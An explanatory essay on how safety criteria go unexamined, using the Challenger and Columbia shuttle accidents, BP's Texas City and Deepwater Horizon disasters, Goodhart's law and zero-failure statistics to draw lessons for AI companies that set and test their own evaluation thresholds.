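# Who Evaluates the Evaluation Criteria: Unexamined Safety Standards in Organizations and in AI Development

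## What it means for a safety criterion to go unexamined

A safety criterion is the rule an organization uses to decide that something is safe enough. Highway departments have rules for the width of a traffic lane, factories for the number of injuries in a year, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) for the dangerous abilities a model may show before it needs extra safeguards. Most everyday safety work consists of checking results against these rules. People check much less often whether a rule still matches the danger it is meant to limit, and in some organizations nobody is responsible for doing so.

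Unexamined criteria contributed to the space shuttle accidents, a fatal explosion at a BP refinery, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and JPMorgan's 2012 trading losses. AI companies now face the same problem, which is awkward for them because they largely write the criteria for their own models and run many of the tests themselves. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that the tests and the models come from the same competitive pressures, so the tests are never fully independent of the models.

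### Checking the result and checking the criterion

*Nominal and Substantive Safety*, a guide to exceptions from highway design standards, says a road design has "nominal safety" if it meets the minimum standard. The minimum lane width on a US Interstate highway is 12 feet, so a design with 12-foot lanes has nominal safety and one with 11-foot lanes does not, even though narrowing a lane slightly changes the real risk only a little.

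Substantive safety is a road's actual record of crashes, injuries and deaths. In 1999, the safety researcher Ezra Hauer distinguished it from nominal safety, which is compliance with design standards. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) discusses the distinction in its *Introduction to the Highway Safety Manual*. According to FHWA, the origins of design standards show that the link to safety that engineers tend to presume often does not exist, because other considerations also shaped the numbers. Many state agencies had sophisticated systems for tracking the condition of bridges and pavement, but nothing comparable for safety.

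Measuring the lane takes a tape and an afternoon, but it only checks the result. Reviewing the criterion means finding out whether roads with 12-foot lanes have fewer crashes than roads with 11-foot lanes. That takes years of crash records, and it changes nothing unless someone can rewrite the design manual. Highway departments also grant design exceptions, a type of waiver that lets a project go ahead below the minimum. A waiver leaves the criterion in force but sets it aside for one case, so a department can easily grant one without learning anything about whether the criterion was right.

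The metric is the quantity that someone measures, here lane width in feet. The threshold is the value of the metric at which a decision must change, here 12. Lane width is also a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of what they care about, which is preventing road deaths. Safety work can hardly do without proxies, because nobody wants to wait for deaths to learn that a road is dangerous, and there may be no record of the rarest disasters.

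The quality of a proxy depends on its construct validity, the degree to which it measures the property it is said to measure. A mathematics exam with long, convoluted questions may mostly measure reading ability, in which case raising the pass mark would only select for better readers. Organizations can similarly spend years arguing about the threshold for a safety metric that doesn't measure safety well.

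### Twenty trials without a failure

Suppose a company's rule is to run a new system 20 times and release it if it never fails. The system runs 20 times without failing, so it passes.

How often might it really fail? Call the true failure rate *p*, and assume that the trials are independent and that *p* is the same in each. The chance of a single clean trial is 1 − *p*, and the chance of 20 in a row is (1 − *p*)^20. Now look for the failure rate at which a clean run would be a 5% fluke:

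(1 − *p*)^20 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

At 95% confidence, the data rule out only failure rates above about 14%. A system that fails one time in ten would pass this test about 12% of the time, and one that fails one time in twenty would pass about 36% of the time.

Surgeons meet the same problem when they report operations without complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that after *n* cases with no bad event, the upper 95% limit on the risk is about 3/*n*. They give this shortcut for *n* above 30. At 20 it yields 15%, which is a little too high, so the exact formula is better here. By the same shortcut, the company would need about 300 trials without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to support a claim that it is below one in a thousand.

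Whether 20 trials were enough depends on how often the system will run and what a failure does. A failure rate that could be as high as 14% may be tolerable if a failure misfiles an email, but not if the system controls a valve on a chemical tank. The result "0 out of 20" can't settle this, so somebody has to ask why the rule required 20 trials. They also have to ask whether the trials resembled real use, because the calculation doesn't apply to conditions that the trials left out.

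The 14% itself depends on choices. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, take a Bayesian approach, which starts with a prior (a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed before the test) and updates it with the data. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, the upper limit after 20 clean trials is 13.3%. With other priors that statisticians also consider neutral, the limit can be much lower, even close to zero. They advise basing the prior on what one knows about the system and reporting the whole range of uncertainty.

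They also show that a cautious figure can mislead. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a metabolic disorder in an experimental screening program that had previously produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no positives. Using the cautious upper limit for the test's false-positive rate, the chance that she had the disorder was just under 2%. Using the best estimate of that rate, based on everything the three knew about the test, the chance was 5.3%. The cautious limit made the disorder seem less likely because a higher false-positive rate makes a positive result weaker evidence of disease. A reviewer therefore has to know what decision a number will be used for before calling it conservative.

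### Four ways a criterion fails

Sometimes the criterion has measured the wrong thing from the start. A diner who judges a restaurant's hygiene by its tablecloths won't judge it any better by becoming stricter about tablecloths. The company with the 20 trials has a milder version of this problem. Its metric may be fine, but it ran too few trials to support its conclusion.

Other criteria start out sound and loosen step by step. A household throws milk away on the printed date, then a day late, then four days late, because nobody has been ill yet. Each small step has some evidence behind it, but the evidence is only that no failures have occurred, usually in far fewer than 20 trials. In the history of the space shuttle, this pattern is called normalization of deviance.

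People can also game a metric, improving it without improving what it stands for. Programmers judged by lines of code write long, repetitive code. Gasser and colleagues give that example and the much graver one of Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognized emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. Gaming need not involve deceit, since teachers who drill their classes for a standardized test may be doing exactly what the school asked.

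Finally, a system can outgrow its criterion. Suppose a family adds an upper floor to its house but keeps the single smoke alarm that was adequate for two rooms. The alarm still passes its monthly test, and nobody has cheated or lowered a standard. This failure is probably the hardest to notice from inside, because every passing result is still accurate.

Real cases mix these problems, but trying to separate them is useful because they leave different evidence. When a criterion has been loosened, there are records of revisions and waivers. When a metric is being gamed, it tends to keep improving while accidents do not become rarer. When a system has outgrown its criterion, the evidence is in the history of changes to the system, which the people who run the test may never see. A metric that was wrong from the start may leave no evidence in the organization's records, and it can take an outside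 comparison or an accident to expose it.

### Goodhart's law

The standard account of why metrics become unreliable when used as targets comes from central banking. In 1971 the British monetary authorities adopted a new approach to managing money. Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, described running it as troublesome in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). His later recollection, *Goodhart's law* (reposted in 2018), explains that central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly. Each bank therefore picked a measure of the money supply as an intermediate target, generally the one that had moved most steadily with national income until then. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, especially for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

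At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone trying to use it for control. The version people usually quote is a later, blunter one from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." One of her examples was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone is expected to get one, the less anyone can infer from it about the student who has it.

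Goodhart calls his remark a throwaway line based on limited observation. The early 1970s also brought an oil shock and a property crash, which would have disturbed the relationships anyway. His better evidence is that the targeted measures fared worst, even though all the measures went through the same shocks. But this may also be because of how the targets were chosen. A bank that picks whichever relationship looked steadiest in the past is picking partly on luck, which would not last even without pressure on the measure. A safety manager who chooses the indicator that best fitted the last decade's accidents runs the same risk.

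Goodhart's law has held up well as a warning about incentives. In Goodhart's account, the people under control change their behavior to meet the target. The people in control also want to report that the target was met, and may ignore manipulation when they see it. Popular versions usually omit the part about the people in control, which matters a good deal for safety because the manager who checks the number is often the one whose performance it measures.

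### Single-loop and double-loop learning

Goodhart's law explains how a metric becomes unreliable, but not why an organization full of intelligent people keeps using it. In *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, Chris Argyris (1982) offered an explanation using the example of a thermostat. A thermostat set to 68 degrees compares the room's temperature with that setting and turns the heat on or off. Argyris called this single-loop learning, which corrects errors without changing the program that defines them. In double-loop learning, the thermostat would also evaluate whether 68 was the right setting.

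By this account, nearly all learning in organizations is single-loop, including much that looks like self-criticism. Quality control is single-loop, and Argyris put audits of quality control in the same class. An audit can confirm that every inspector filled in every form correctly without checking whether the forms cover the right things.

Argyris gave a practical reason for this. Senior managers cannot follow every job, so they set a standard with a tolerance and step in when results fall outside it. To compare many sites, they need abstract figures about outcomes. The details of the work stay with the people who do it. They are the most likely to notice that a figure has stopped meaning anything, but they may have reasons to keep quiet. Correcting an error within the rules is routine, but an error is much harder to bring up when the objectives need to be re-examined or a department will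 get into trouble. Some employees withhold information from senior managers or doctor it, and the managers respond with tighter monitoring.

One of Argyris's cases was a large newspaper whose top managers competed with each other instead of cooperating. They wanted a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system, and he doubted it would help. A year after both were in place, some errors had disappeared, but the harder ones had become less visible because they were now tangled up in the new system. The case illustrates how a new metric can hide the problem it was meant to solve. Argyris drew his general claims from organizations that he and his colleagues had studied, and those cases can't prove that all organizations are like this.

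### Who reviews the review

Any proposal to review criteria runs into a regress, because the reviewers use criteria too. A panel that asks whether 20 trials were enough needs a view of how much risk is acceptable and what counts as evidence, and that view could also be wrong. Argyris observed that quality-control departments soon develop quality problems of their own and handle them with the same management theory as everyone else. The Hubble Space Telescope shows how serious the consequences can be. Gasser and colleagues recall that the contractor's measurements had confirmed the shape of the main mirror before the launch in 1990, but the mirror was off by about two microns, enough to blur the pictures. The measuring instruments were out of calibration, and nobody had made an effective independent cross-check. No reviewer can end the regress, but one with different instruments and interests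 can at least make different mistakes.

Since somebody always has to stop checking somewhere, it helps to ask of any particular case where the checking stopped, and why there. Five questions bring that out:

1. Who set the criterion?
2. Who could change it? This is often a different person or body, and sometimes it is nobody in particular.
3. What evidence was there, at the time, that the criterion was wrong?
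4. Who could have acted on that evidence? Knowing about a problem and having the standing to stop a launch or a release are different things.
5. What changed afterwards: the criterion, the people allowed to change it, or only the behavior under it?

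## The space shuttle: damage limits that moved

NASA, the US space agency, lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with seven astronauts aboard. Both accidents began with a kind of damage that the original design did not allow but that engineers had seen repeatedly on earlier flights. Each safe landing made the damage seem more acceptable, and NASA's idea of what was safe enough shifted to include it.

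### A joint that opened when it should have closed

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built each one from steel cases stacked end to end. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around every joint to hold in the burning gas. Putty shielded the rings from the heat. The designers expected the gas to push on the putty at ignition, compressing the air behind it, which would then press the primary ring into the gap between the cases. The secondary ring was a backup.

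Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the O-rings, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986). The original criterion therefore allowed no erosion.

In 1977, four years before the first flight, Thiokol filled a case with water under pressure and found that the metal at the joint bent apart instead of together, which loosened the rings just when they had to seal. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable" and recommended a redesign. He then drafted two memos of protest, which his branch chief signed, but the commission found no reply to either.

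By December 1982, more tests had persuaded Marshall's managers that the secondary ring might not work once the joint had bent. They changed the joint's rating from "1R", which meant it had a backup, to "1", which meant a single leak could destroy the shuttle. The program's rules required such systems to survive a failure, so NASA approved a waiver less than a week before the next launch. Even so, Glynn Lunney, a senior shuttle manager involved in the waiver, still assumed that both seals would work in all but extreme cases, and some Marshall and Thiokol documents kept the old rating long afterwards.

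### From no damage to a permitted depth

Hot gas first eroded a primary O-ring on the second flight, in November 1981, to a depth of 0.053 inches. Marshall did not enter the damage in its problem-tracking system, and no one reported it at the top level of the next flight readiness review, a series of meetings in which the contractor and then successive levels of NASA managers agreed that a shuttle was fit to launch.

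The reviews began using a numerical limit on erosion in early 1984, after two primary rings came back eroded from the tenth flight. Thiokol had calculated that a jet of gas passing through a hole in the putty could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed at high pressure. Marshall accepted the difference, about 5%, as a safety margin, and headquarters approved the next flight knowing that some erosion was possible. NASA could now fly without first keeping hot gas away from the rings, as long as the expected damage stayed within the limit.

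The procedure for checking the seals was probably making the erosion worse. Technicians tested each joint by pumping air between the two rings, and the air could blow holes in the putty. In the first nine flights, when test pressures were lower, only one field joint (a joint between cases) showed damage. After NASA raised the pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half of the missions had field joint damage. Both organizations knew of the connection but kept the higher pressure, because at lower pressures the putty could hold back the air and let a faulty ring pass the test.

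In January 1985 a shuttle took off in the coldest launch until then, with its joints at 53°F. Soot got past primary O-rings, and for the first time heat reached a secondary one. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature made such leaks more likely, but that the condition is "not desirable but is acceptable." An 18-page briefing on the problem had shrunk by the time it reached headquarters to a single chart, which did not mention temperature.

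A few months later, in June 1985, Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found erosion beyond the limit. The primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed. The secondary ring had also eroded somewhat, but it held. The calculated maximum of 0.090 inches, which a newer analysis had lowered to 0.070, applied only if the primary ring sealed.

Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, responded with a launch constraint, which formally barred flights until someone had resolved the problem or given good reason to think it would not recur. He then waived it for six flights in a row, and nozzle rings eroded on four of them. He justified the waivers by arguing that the earlier, gentler leak check had missed a faulty ring and that the stronger check would catch the next one. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pointed out that if the analysis had been wrong for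 the nozzle joint, it was also suspect for the field joints. Mulloy said that lifting the constraint meant checking that recent damage was "within our experience base", but any damage that a shuttle survived became part of that experience.

Another commissioner, Robert Hotz, told Mulloy that as the experience of erosion went up, "your criteria for, say, flight went up too." Mulloy agreed that this was true in the case where the primary ring had not sealed.

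Challenger took off on January 28, 1986, with its booster joints at about 31°F. A field joint in the right booster leaked, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight. The night before, managers had looked at temperatures only for the flights with damaged rings and had seen no pattern. When the commission included the flights without damage, it counted damage on three of 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. Thiokol also had bench tests from the previous June in which a compressed ring at 50°F failed to spring back into contact within ten minutes.

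### Feynman's objection to the "safety factor of three"

Before Challenger's last flight, officials had noted that the worst erosion on the cold flight of January 1985 went only one-third of the way to the ring's center. Because a ring in tests had failed only when cut all the way to the center, they concluded that they had "a safety factor of three." In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman explained why they had no safety factor.

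Engineers may design a bridge to carry three times its expected load, to allow for overloaded trucks or flaws in the steel. If a beam cracks one-third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed. The bridge does not have a safety factor of three just because two-thirds of the beam is intact. The crack means that the designers misunderstood the load or the material, and the same misunderstanding could lead to a deeper crack later. The O-rings, too, should not have eroded at all under their design load.

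The officials' ratio also compared the ring's strength with the damage seen so far, when they needed to compare it with the worst damage that could occur. Erosion varied between flights and joints for reasons that nobody fully understood. Thiokol's mathematical model of erosion relied partly on a curve fitted to data from a similar material, and some of the data points were twice as high as the curve. Because of that source of error alone, Feynman considered it plausible that erosion could be twice as deep as predicted. Gas could also leak past a ring that had not eroded through.

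Working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The record of safe flights was too short to show which estimate was closer. By the previous section's calculation for trials without a failure, the 24 flights before the Challenger accident ruled out only accident rates above about 12% per flight.

It isn't always wrong to raise a limit, and the same issue comes up when AI companies revise their thresholds. Thiokol later found that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, which was useful information about the ring. But the finding didn't show how much of the ring the gas would remove, and the nozzle ring had already lost more than 0.125 inches.

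Feynman found the same "gradually decreasing strictness" in the rules for the shuttle's main engines. The original rule, borrowed from civil aviation, was that two sample engines must each run without failure for twice the time NASA wanted to certify. NASA first applied the rule to individual parts instead of whole engines. When cracks appeared in the turbine blades of a fuel pump, it set the limit at 1,375 seconds of full-power running, the time at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks. This removed the factor of two, and the cracks might have formed even sooner, since the last crack-free inspection was at 1,100 seconds. Finally, officials counted only a broken blade as a failure, not a crack. "With this definition no engine has yet failed," he wrote. He conceded that cracks might grow slowly enough for this to be safe, but NASA had little evidence that they always would.

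### Normalized deviance or overruled engineers?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of how competent people came to accept the erosion. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she called it the normalization of deviance: people come to treat a departure from the rules or the design as normal because no catastrophe immediately follows. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* describes how she reached this view. She set out to test whether the accident was a case of misconduct, which by her definition required broken rules, and spent most of a decade in the archives. She changed her mind when she found that much of what had looked like rule-breaking, including the waivers, was procedure that NASA's own system provided for.

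The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which investigated the second accident, adopted her explanation and described the process. When the damage first appears, engineers analyze it and conclude that the design can tolerate it. That decision sets a precedent. The next incident then seems to confirm that the design is behaving as predicted, and a slightly worse one extends the range of damage that staff have experience with. Staff look at incidents one at a time, with trouble-free flights in between. The shuttle is also an experimental machine with many anomalies on every mission, so one more does not stand out.

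The rival account is that managers knew about the danger and overrode the engineers who warned them. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, recounts testimony from Thiokol's engineers that they had warned Marshall the night before the launch that cold could disable the rings. They said Thiokol executives and Marshall managers had rejected a delay. The commission concluded that managers at both organizations knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had also warned his vice president in writing that if a field joint failed as the nozzle joint had, the result could be "loss of human life." In October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report on the stalled repair effort with the word "HELP!"

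These accounts rest on different evidence. Vaughan's is strong because it draws on a long paper trail from before the accident, when nobody knew the outcome. The case against the managers relies more on testimony given afterwards by people with reputations to defend, although the 1985 memos were also written before the accident. Marshall also broke at least one rule, which required it to report launch constraints to the next level of management. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported the Rogers Commission's finding that Jesse Moore, who headed the final readiness review, did not know that Mulloy had imposed and waived a launch constraint. The commission also found that nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the discussion on the night before the launch.

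Normalization probably explains the early years better, when engineers at Thiokol themselves calculated the limits and recommended flying. It is less convincing for the last seven months, when some of those engineers were writing that people might die. Feynman had compared the flights to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that a person playing roulette knows the gun may be loaded, whereas most people at NASA thought the problem was minor. The objection seems right about most of NASA, but not about everyone on the final call.

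The accounts imply different remedies. NASA could replace a few managers who behaved badly, but if the ordinary review process produced the decision, new managers would eventually make a similar one. Seventeen years later they did, which is the best evidence for Vaughan's account. The Columbia board also endorsed her theory, but that is weaker evidence because she was one of the experts it consulted.

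### Foam becomes a maintenance matter

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the booster joint and set up a safety office at headquarters. This was mostly single-loop learning in Argyris's terms, because it corrected the fault without changing how the program decided which faults were acceptable.

Foam insulation covered the shuttle's external tank, which held supercold fuel. The original requirements said that "no debris shall emanate from the critical zone" of the tank, apart from normal wear caused by heating. The orbiter, the part that carried the crew, had a heat shield so delicate that a thumbnail could mark it. Debris still damaged Columbia on the first shuttle flight, and NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said they would have had difficulty clearing the flight if they had known about the debris in advance.

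NASA kept the debris requirement but, according to the board, never met it on any mission. It changed how it classified the violations. In 1983 a 19-by-12-inch piece came off the left "bipod ramp", a foam wedge where the tank was attached to the orbiter. NASA repaired the tiles and closed the case, with no record of having corrected the cause. After a similar loss in 1992, one office called the damage an "accepted risk", while another said it was not a safety issue. Staff increasingly described foam strikes as "in-family", meaning within past experience, and as a "turnaround" issue, meaning they affected repair time between flights.

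In October 2002 a block of foam about a foot long broke off the same ramp and gouged a booster's insulation. NASA had classified the earlier losses it noticed from the ramp as in-flight anomalies, which it had to resolve before the next launch. This time managers instead assigned a study due after the next launch, then let the deadline slip past Columbia's flight as well. They were also under pressure to deliver a section of the International Space Station by February 2004.

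At the readiness review that month, the manager of the tank project argued that foam had never seriously damaged an orbiter in 112 flights, including three with known foam losses from the bipod ramp. Only those three flights showed what happened when large pieces came off the ramp, and three harmless cases can't rule out a disaster rate of 60% for such losses. NASA had a procedure for revisiting a hazard analysis when the design changed, but not when the hardware behaved in ways the analysis had not allowed for. As a result, the evidence most likely to show that a criterion was wrong did not trigger a review of it.

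On January 16, 2003, foam from the left bipod ramp struck Columbia's left wing 82 seconds into the flight and breached its heat shield. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth.

### A separate owner for requirements and waivers

The board traced part of the problem to the structure of the shuttle program, whose managers were responsible for schedule and budget as well as technical requirements and waivers. The program also funded many of the safety staff who were supposed to check on it. The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the technical standards, have sole power to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. A manager in Mulloy's position could then not lift a constraint on his own flights.

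The board took the idea partly from the US Navy's nuclear reactor and submarine safety programs, where managers cannot relax a requirement without the approval of a separate technical organization. It also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently verifies Air Force launches. Those launches had failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. This gives some support for independent review, but the two groups may have differed in many other ways.

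NASA first placed the new authority under its chief engineer, who delegated it to individual engineers with written warrants. It later moved the authority to the engineering organizations at its field centers, keeping a line of appeal outside the programs. The authority remained separate from program managers, though not quite as the board had described, because the centers also do the programs' work.

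There is little evidence on how well the reform worked. BTW Media recounts that an independent task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the board's 15 recommendations for returning to flight. The first shuttle to fly again, in July 2005, shed a large piece of foam from another part of the tank. Unlike in 2002, NASA stopped flying and redesigned the area before the next launch. The shuttle then flew until 2011 without another orbiter being lost, but the 22 flights after Columbia were too few to show that the reform had made it safer.

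## BP: injury rates as a measure of explosion risk

NASA's engineers measured the kind of damage that later destroyed Challenger, but the oil company BP judged the safety of its refineries mainly by how often workers got hurt, which is a poor guide to whether a refinery will explode. On March 17, 2005, the head of BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever." Six days later, an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180.

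The fullest account of the explosion is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. At the board's urging, BP also commissioned the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. The panel's 2007 report reviewed safety management at all five of BP's US refineries but did not investigate the causes of the explosion.

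### Personal safety and process safety

Personal safety means protecting workers from slips, falls, cuts and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one person at a time. Process safety means keeping flammable, toxic or pressurized material inside the equipment built to hold it. It depends on, among other things, sound pipes, working alarms and well-trained operators. A single failure can kill many people, including people outside the plant.

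Gloves and handrails prevent many injuries, but they don't stop a pipe from corroding from the inside. The Baker Panel found that BP had greatly improved personal safety but had material deficiencies in process safety at all five refineries. A careless company will probably neglect both kinds of safety, but BP shows that a company can improve one while the other remains deficient. The injury rate has good construct validity as a measure of everyday accidents, but BP was using it to measure explosion risk. AI companies can make the same mistake with benchmark scores.

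### How the rate can fall while the danger grows

The usual formula is:

injury rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

A recordable injury is roughly one that needs more than first aid. A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours in a year, so the rate is the number of injuries per 100 workers per year. The official US version leaves out deaths. BP included them but counted a death the same as an injury.

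Suppose a refinery's 1,000 workers put in 2 million hours a year. In the first year they have 20 recordable injuries, a rate of 2.0 per 200,000 hours worked. Managers then start a campaign to get workers to wear gloves and hold handrails, and the next year there are 10 injuries, a rate of 1.0. To save money, the managers also postpone pipe inspections, and leaks of flammable material rise from 10 a year to 20. None of the leaks ignites. If each leak has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an explosion, the yearly risk of an explosion has doubled from about 1% to about 2%, even though the injury rate has halved.

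Waiting for more data would not help much. The injury rate counts a death the same as a cut hand, and each adds 0.1. If an explosion would kill 15 people and has a 2% chance of happening each year, it causes an average of 0.3 deaths a year, which adds 0.03 to the rate. In the year of the explosion, the 15 deaths would raise the rate by 1.5.

### The tower at Texas City

On the morning of March 23, operators were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped in flammable liquid for over three hours without letting any out. The tower's level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. About 15 minutes before the explosion, the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control room display showed less than 8 feet. A separate high-level alarm never went off.

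The liquid overflowed into a pipe, pushed open the relief valves, and shot out of a vent stack that opened straight to the air. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapor. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum below the stack.

The refinery had come close to this before. In the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups. Flammable material had also escaped from the same stack in eight earlier incidents, only two of which led to a safety investigation. Events like these affect an injury rate only if they hurt someone.

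### What BP's managers knew

BP's own engineers had already identified this problem. In 2000, the company's refinery at Grangemouth in Scotland had a large fire and two other serious incidents. Three senior BP process safety engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, published the lessons in 2004. They warned that figures such as days away from work were not a good indication of process safety, and they recommended separate indicators for major hazards.

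BP also had warnings from Texas City itself. A 2002 study, which BP shared with executives in London, counted more than 80 leaks of flammable material in two years and raised "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident." It also rated the refinery's personal safety as excellent. An internal audit in 2003 found that personal safety was strong but equipment was in poor condition. In 2004, three major accidents killed three workers. The Chemical Safety Board, citing the Baker Panel, reported that incidents in which material escaped from equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

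In January 2005, consultants who had surveyed more than 1,000 employees reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents." Workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts." A business plan dated eight days before the explosion warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months."

Some of this information never reached BP's top management. A 2004 report to the chief executive praised "real advancements" in safety and left out the three accidents at Texas City. But in February 2005 the refinery's managers told visiting vice presidents about the deaths, the survey and the poor condition of the equipment. BP's vice president for safety in refining said senior executives had considered intervening further but decided not to because injury rates had improved. That statement is the most direct evidence that injury rates affected a decision.

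The injury rate also helped determine pay. Executives in London approved payouts under the refinery's bonus plan, which gave costs a weight of 50% and safety 10%. In 2003 and 2004, the injury rate was the plan's only safety measure. The refinery's process safety team tracked other figures but could not make them count toward bonuses. One was the share of safety follow-up tasks completed on time, which had been part of the bonus formula until 2003. That share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the team's manager noted that the decline followed its removal from the formula.

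BP's injury rate probably made its cost cuts look harmless. In the Baker Panel's view, the rate gave BP "a false sense of confidence." It is less likely that executives would have refused to pay for repairs whatever the figures showed, in which case a better metric would not have saved anyone. BP had set a target of cutting costs by 25% in 1999, and it ordered another 25% cut for 2005. The head of the refinery argued against the second cut and got less than half of the money back. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting had impaired process safety, while the Baker Panel lacked the information to say whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money from safety.

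The panel observed that other companies also used injury rates to measure process safety. The federal workplace safety regulator concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, which made it less likely to look closely at a refinery like Texas City.

### Deepwater Horizon

The same mistake recurred offshore five years later. On April 20, 2010, oil and gas surged up BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP had hired from Transocean. Eleven workers died, and the rig sank two days later. Human Factors 101's *Macondo (Deepwater Horizon)* puts the spill at 4 million barrels or more.

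BP's 2009 safety report for the Gulf looked good, with no deaths and no days of work missed because of injuries among its own employees. BP had partly learned the lesson of Texas City, and was also counting leaks, fires and other process safety incidents there. But according to the Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), the report had no numbers for overdue inspections or for completed assessments of major accident risks. It also left out well kicks, which are unplanned flows of oil or gas into a well that can lead to a blowout, although several rigs working for BP had experienced them.

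BP's individual performance plans included injury rates but not several of the other indicators. The vice president in charge of drilling had targets for cutting costs but none for process safety.

In September 2009, Transocean's president, Steven Newman, wrote to senior managers that the company's leading indicators, which should warn of accidents in advance, were just counts of incidents and "have nothing to do with actually preventing accidents." He had more authority to act than NASA's engineers had, but the safety part of executives' bonuses for 2010 still depended on the injury rate and a score for how severe incidents could have been. The board's compensation committee, not its health and safety committee, set those targets.

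Under this formula, executives earned 115% of the target safety payout for the year of the blowout. The committee reduced this to about 67% because of the deaths, but the company still called 2010 its "best year in safety." After a public outcry, the chief executive apologized and the executives gave their safety bonuses to the families of the dead. The formula can easily produce such a result because 11 deaths add only 0.055 to the injury rate of a company with 20,000 full-time workers.

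### Why the lesson stayed onshore

The Baker Panel's charter limited its review to BP's US refineries, and its recommendations to BP's board and managers were mainly about those refineries. BP ran exploration and drilling as a separate business and left most safety work to each business. After Texas City, BP built a stronger companywide system for managing risk, but the Chemical Safety Board found that the rollout lagged behind the planning and drilling of the Macondo well.

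Contracting made this worse because the well was BP's and the rig was Transocean's, so each company controlled only some of the safeguards. In 2008 a presentation to BP's drilling leaders proposed a detailed division of responsibility for these safeguards between BP and its contractors, but BP never put it into practice. It also did not use its contracts to extend its new system to hired rigs, although the system required this.

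Transocean's safety program also directed attention toward visible, everyday hazards. Every worker on the rig had to submit a daily card describing safe or unsafe behavior, such as a colleague not wearing safety glasses. Some workers held back because they had seen people punished over the cards, and safety meetings focused on the number of cards submitted. Even in a 2004 assessment of the rig's major hazards, almost all of the 27 recommendations were about personal safety, according to EHS Today's *A Better Process Safety Management System Might Have Revealed Deepwater Horizon Deficiencies*.

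### Counting leaks and near misses

After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union to develop a standard set of process safety indicators. API published them as Recommended Practice 754, or RP 754, in April 2010, the month of the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Keim, testifying for API, described four tiers, running from actual harm to weaknesses that might lead to it:

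| Tier | What it counts | Who defines it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Escapes of material with greater consequences | The standard |
| 2 | Escapes of material with lesser consequences | The standard |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as a relief valve having to open | Each company |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management, such as inspections done on time | Each company |

Under the American Petroleum Institute's *Recommended Practice 754* (RP 754), the Texas City explosion would be a Tier 1 event. The earlier startups in which liquid rose above the gauge's range would fit Tier 3, and the declining share of completed safety tasks would fit Tier 4. Companies report Tiers 1 and 2 publicly and use the others mainly to manage their own plants. RP 754 was written for refineries and petrochemical plants, but its third edition, from 2021, has an annex for drilling.

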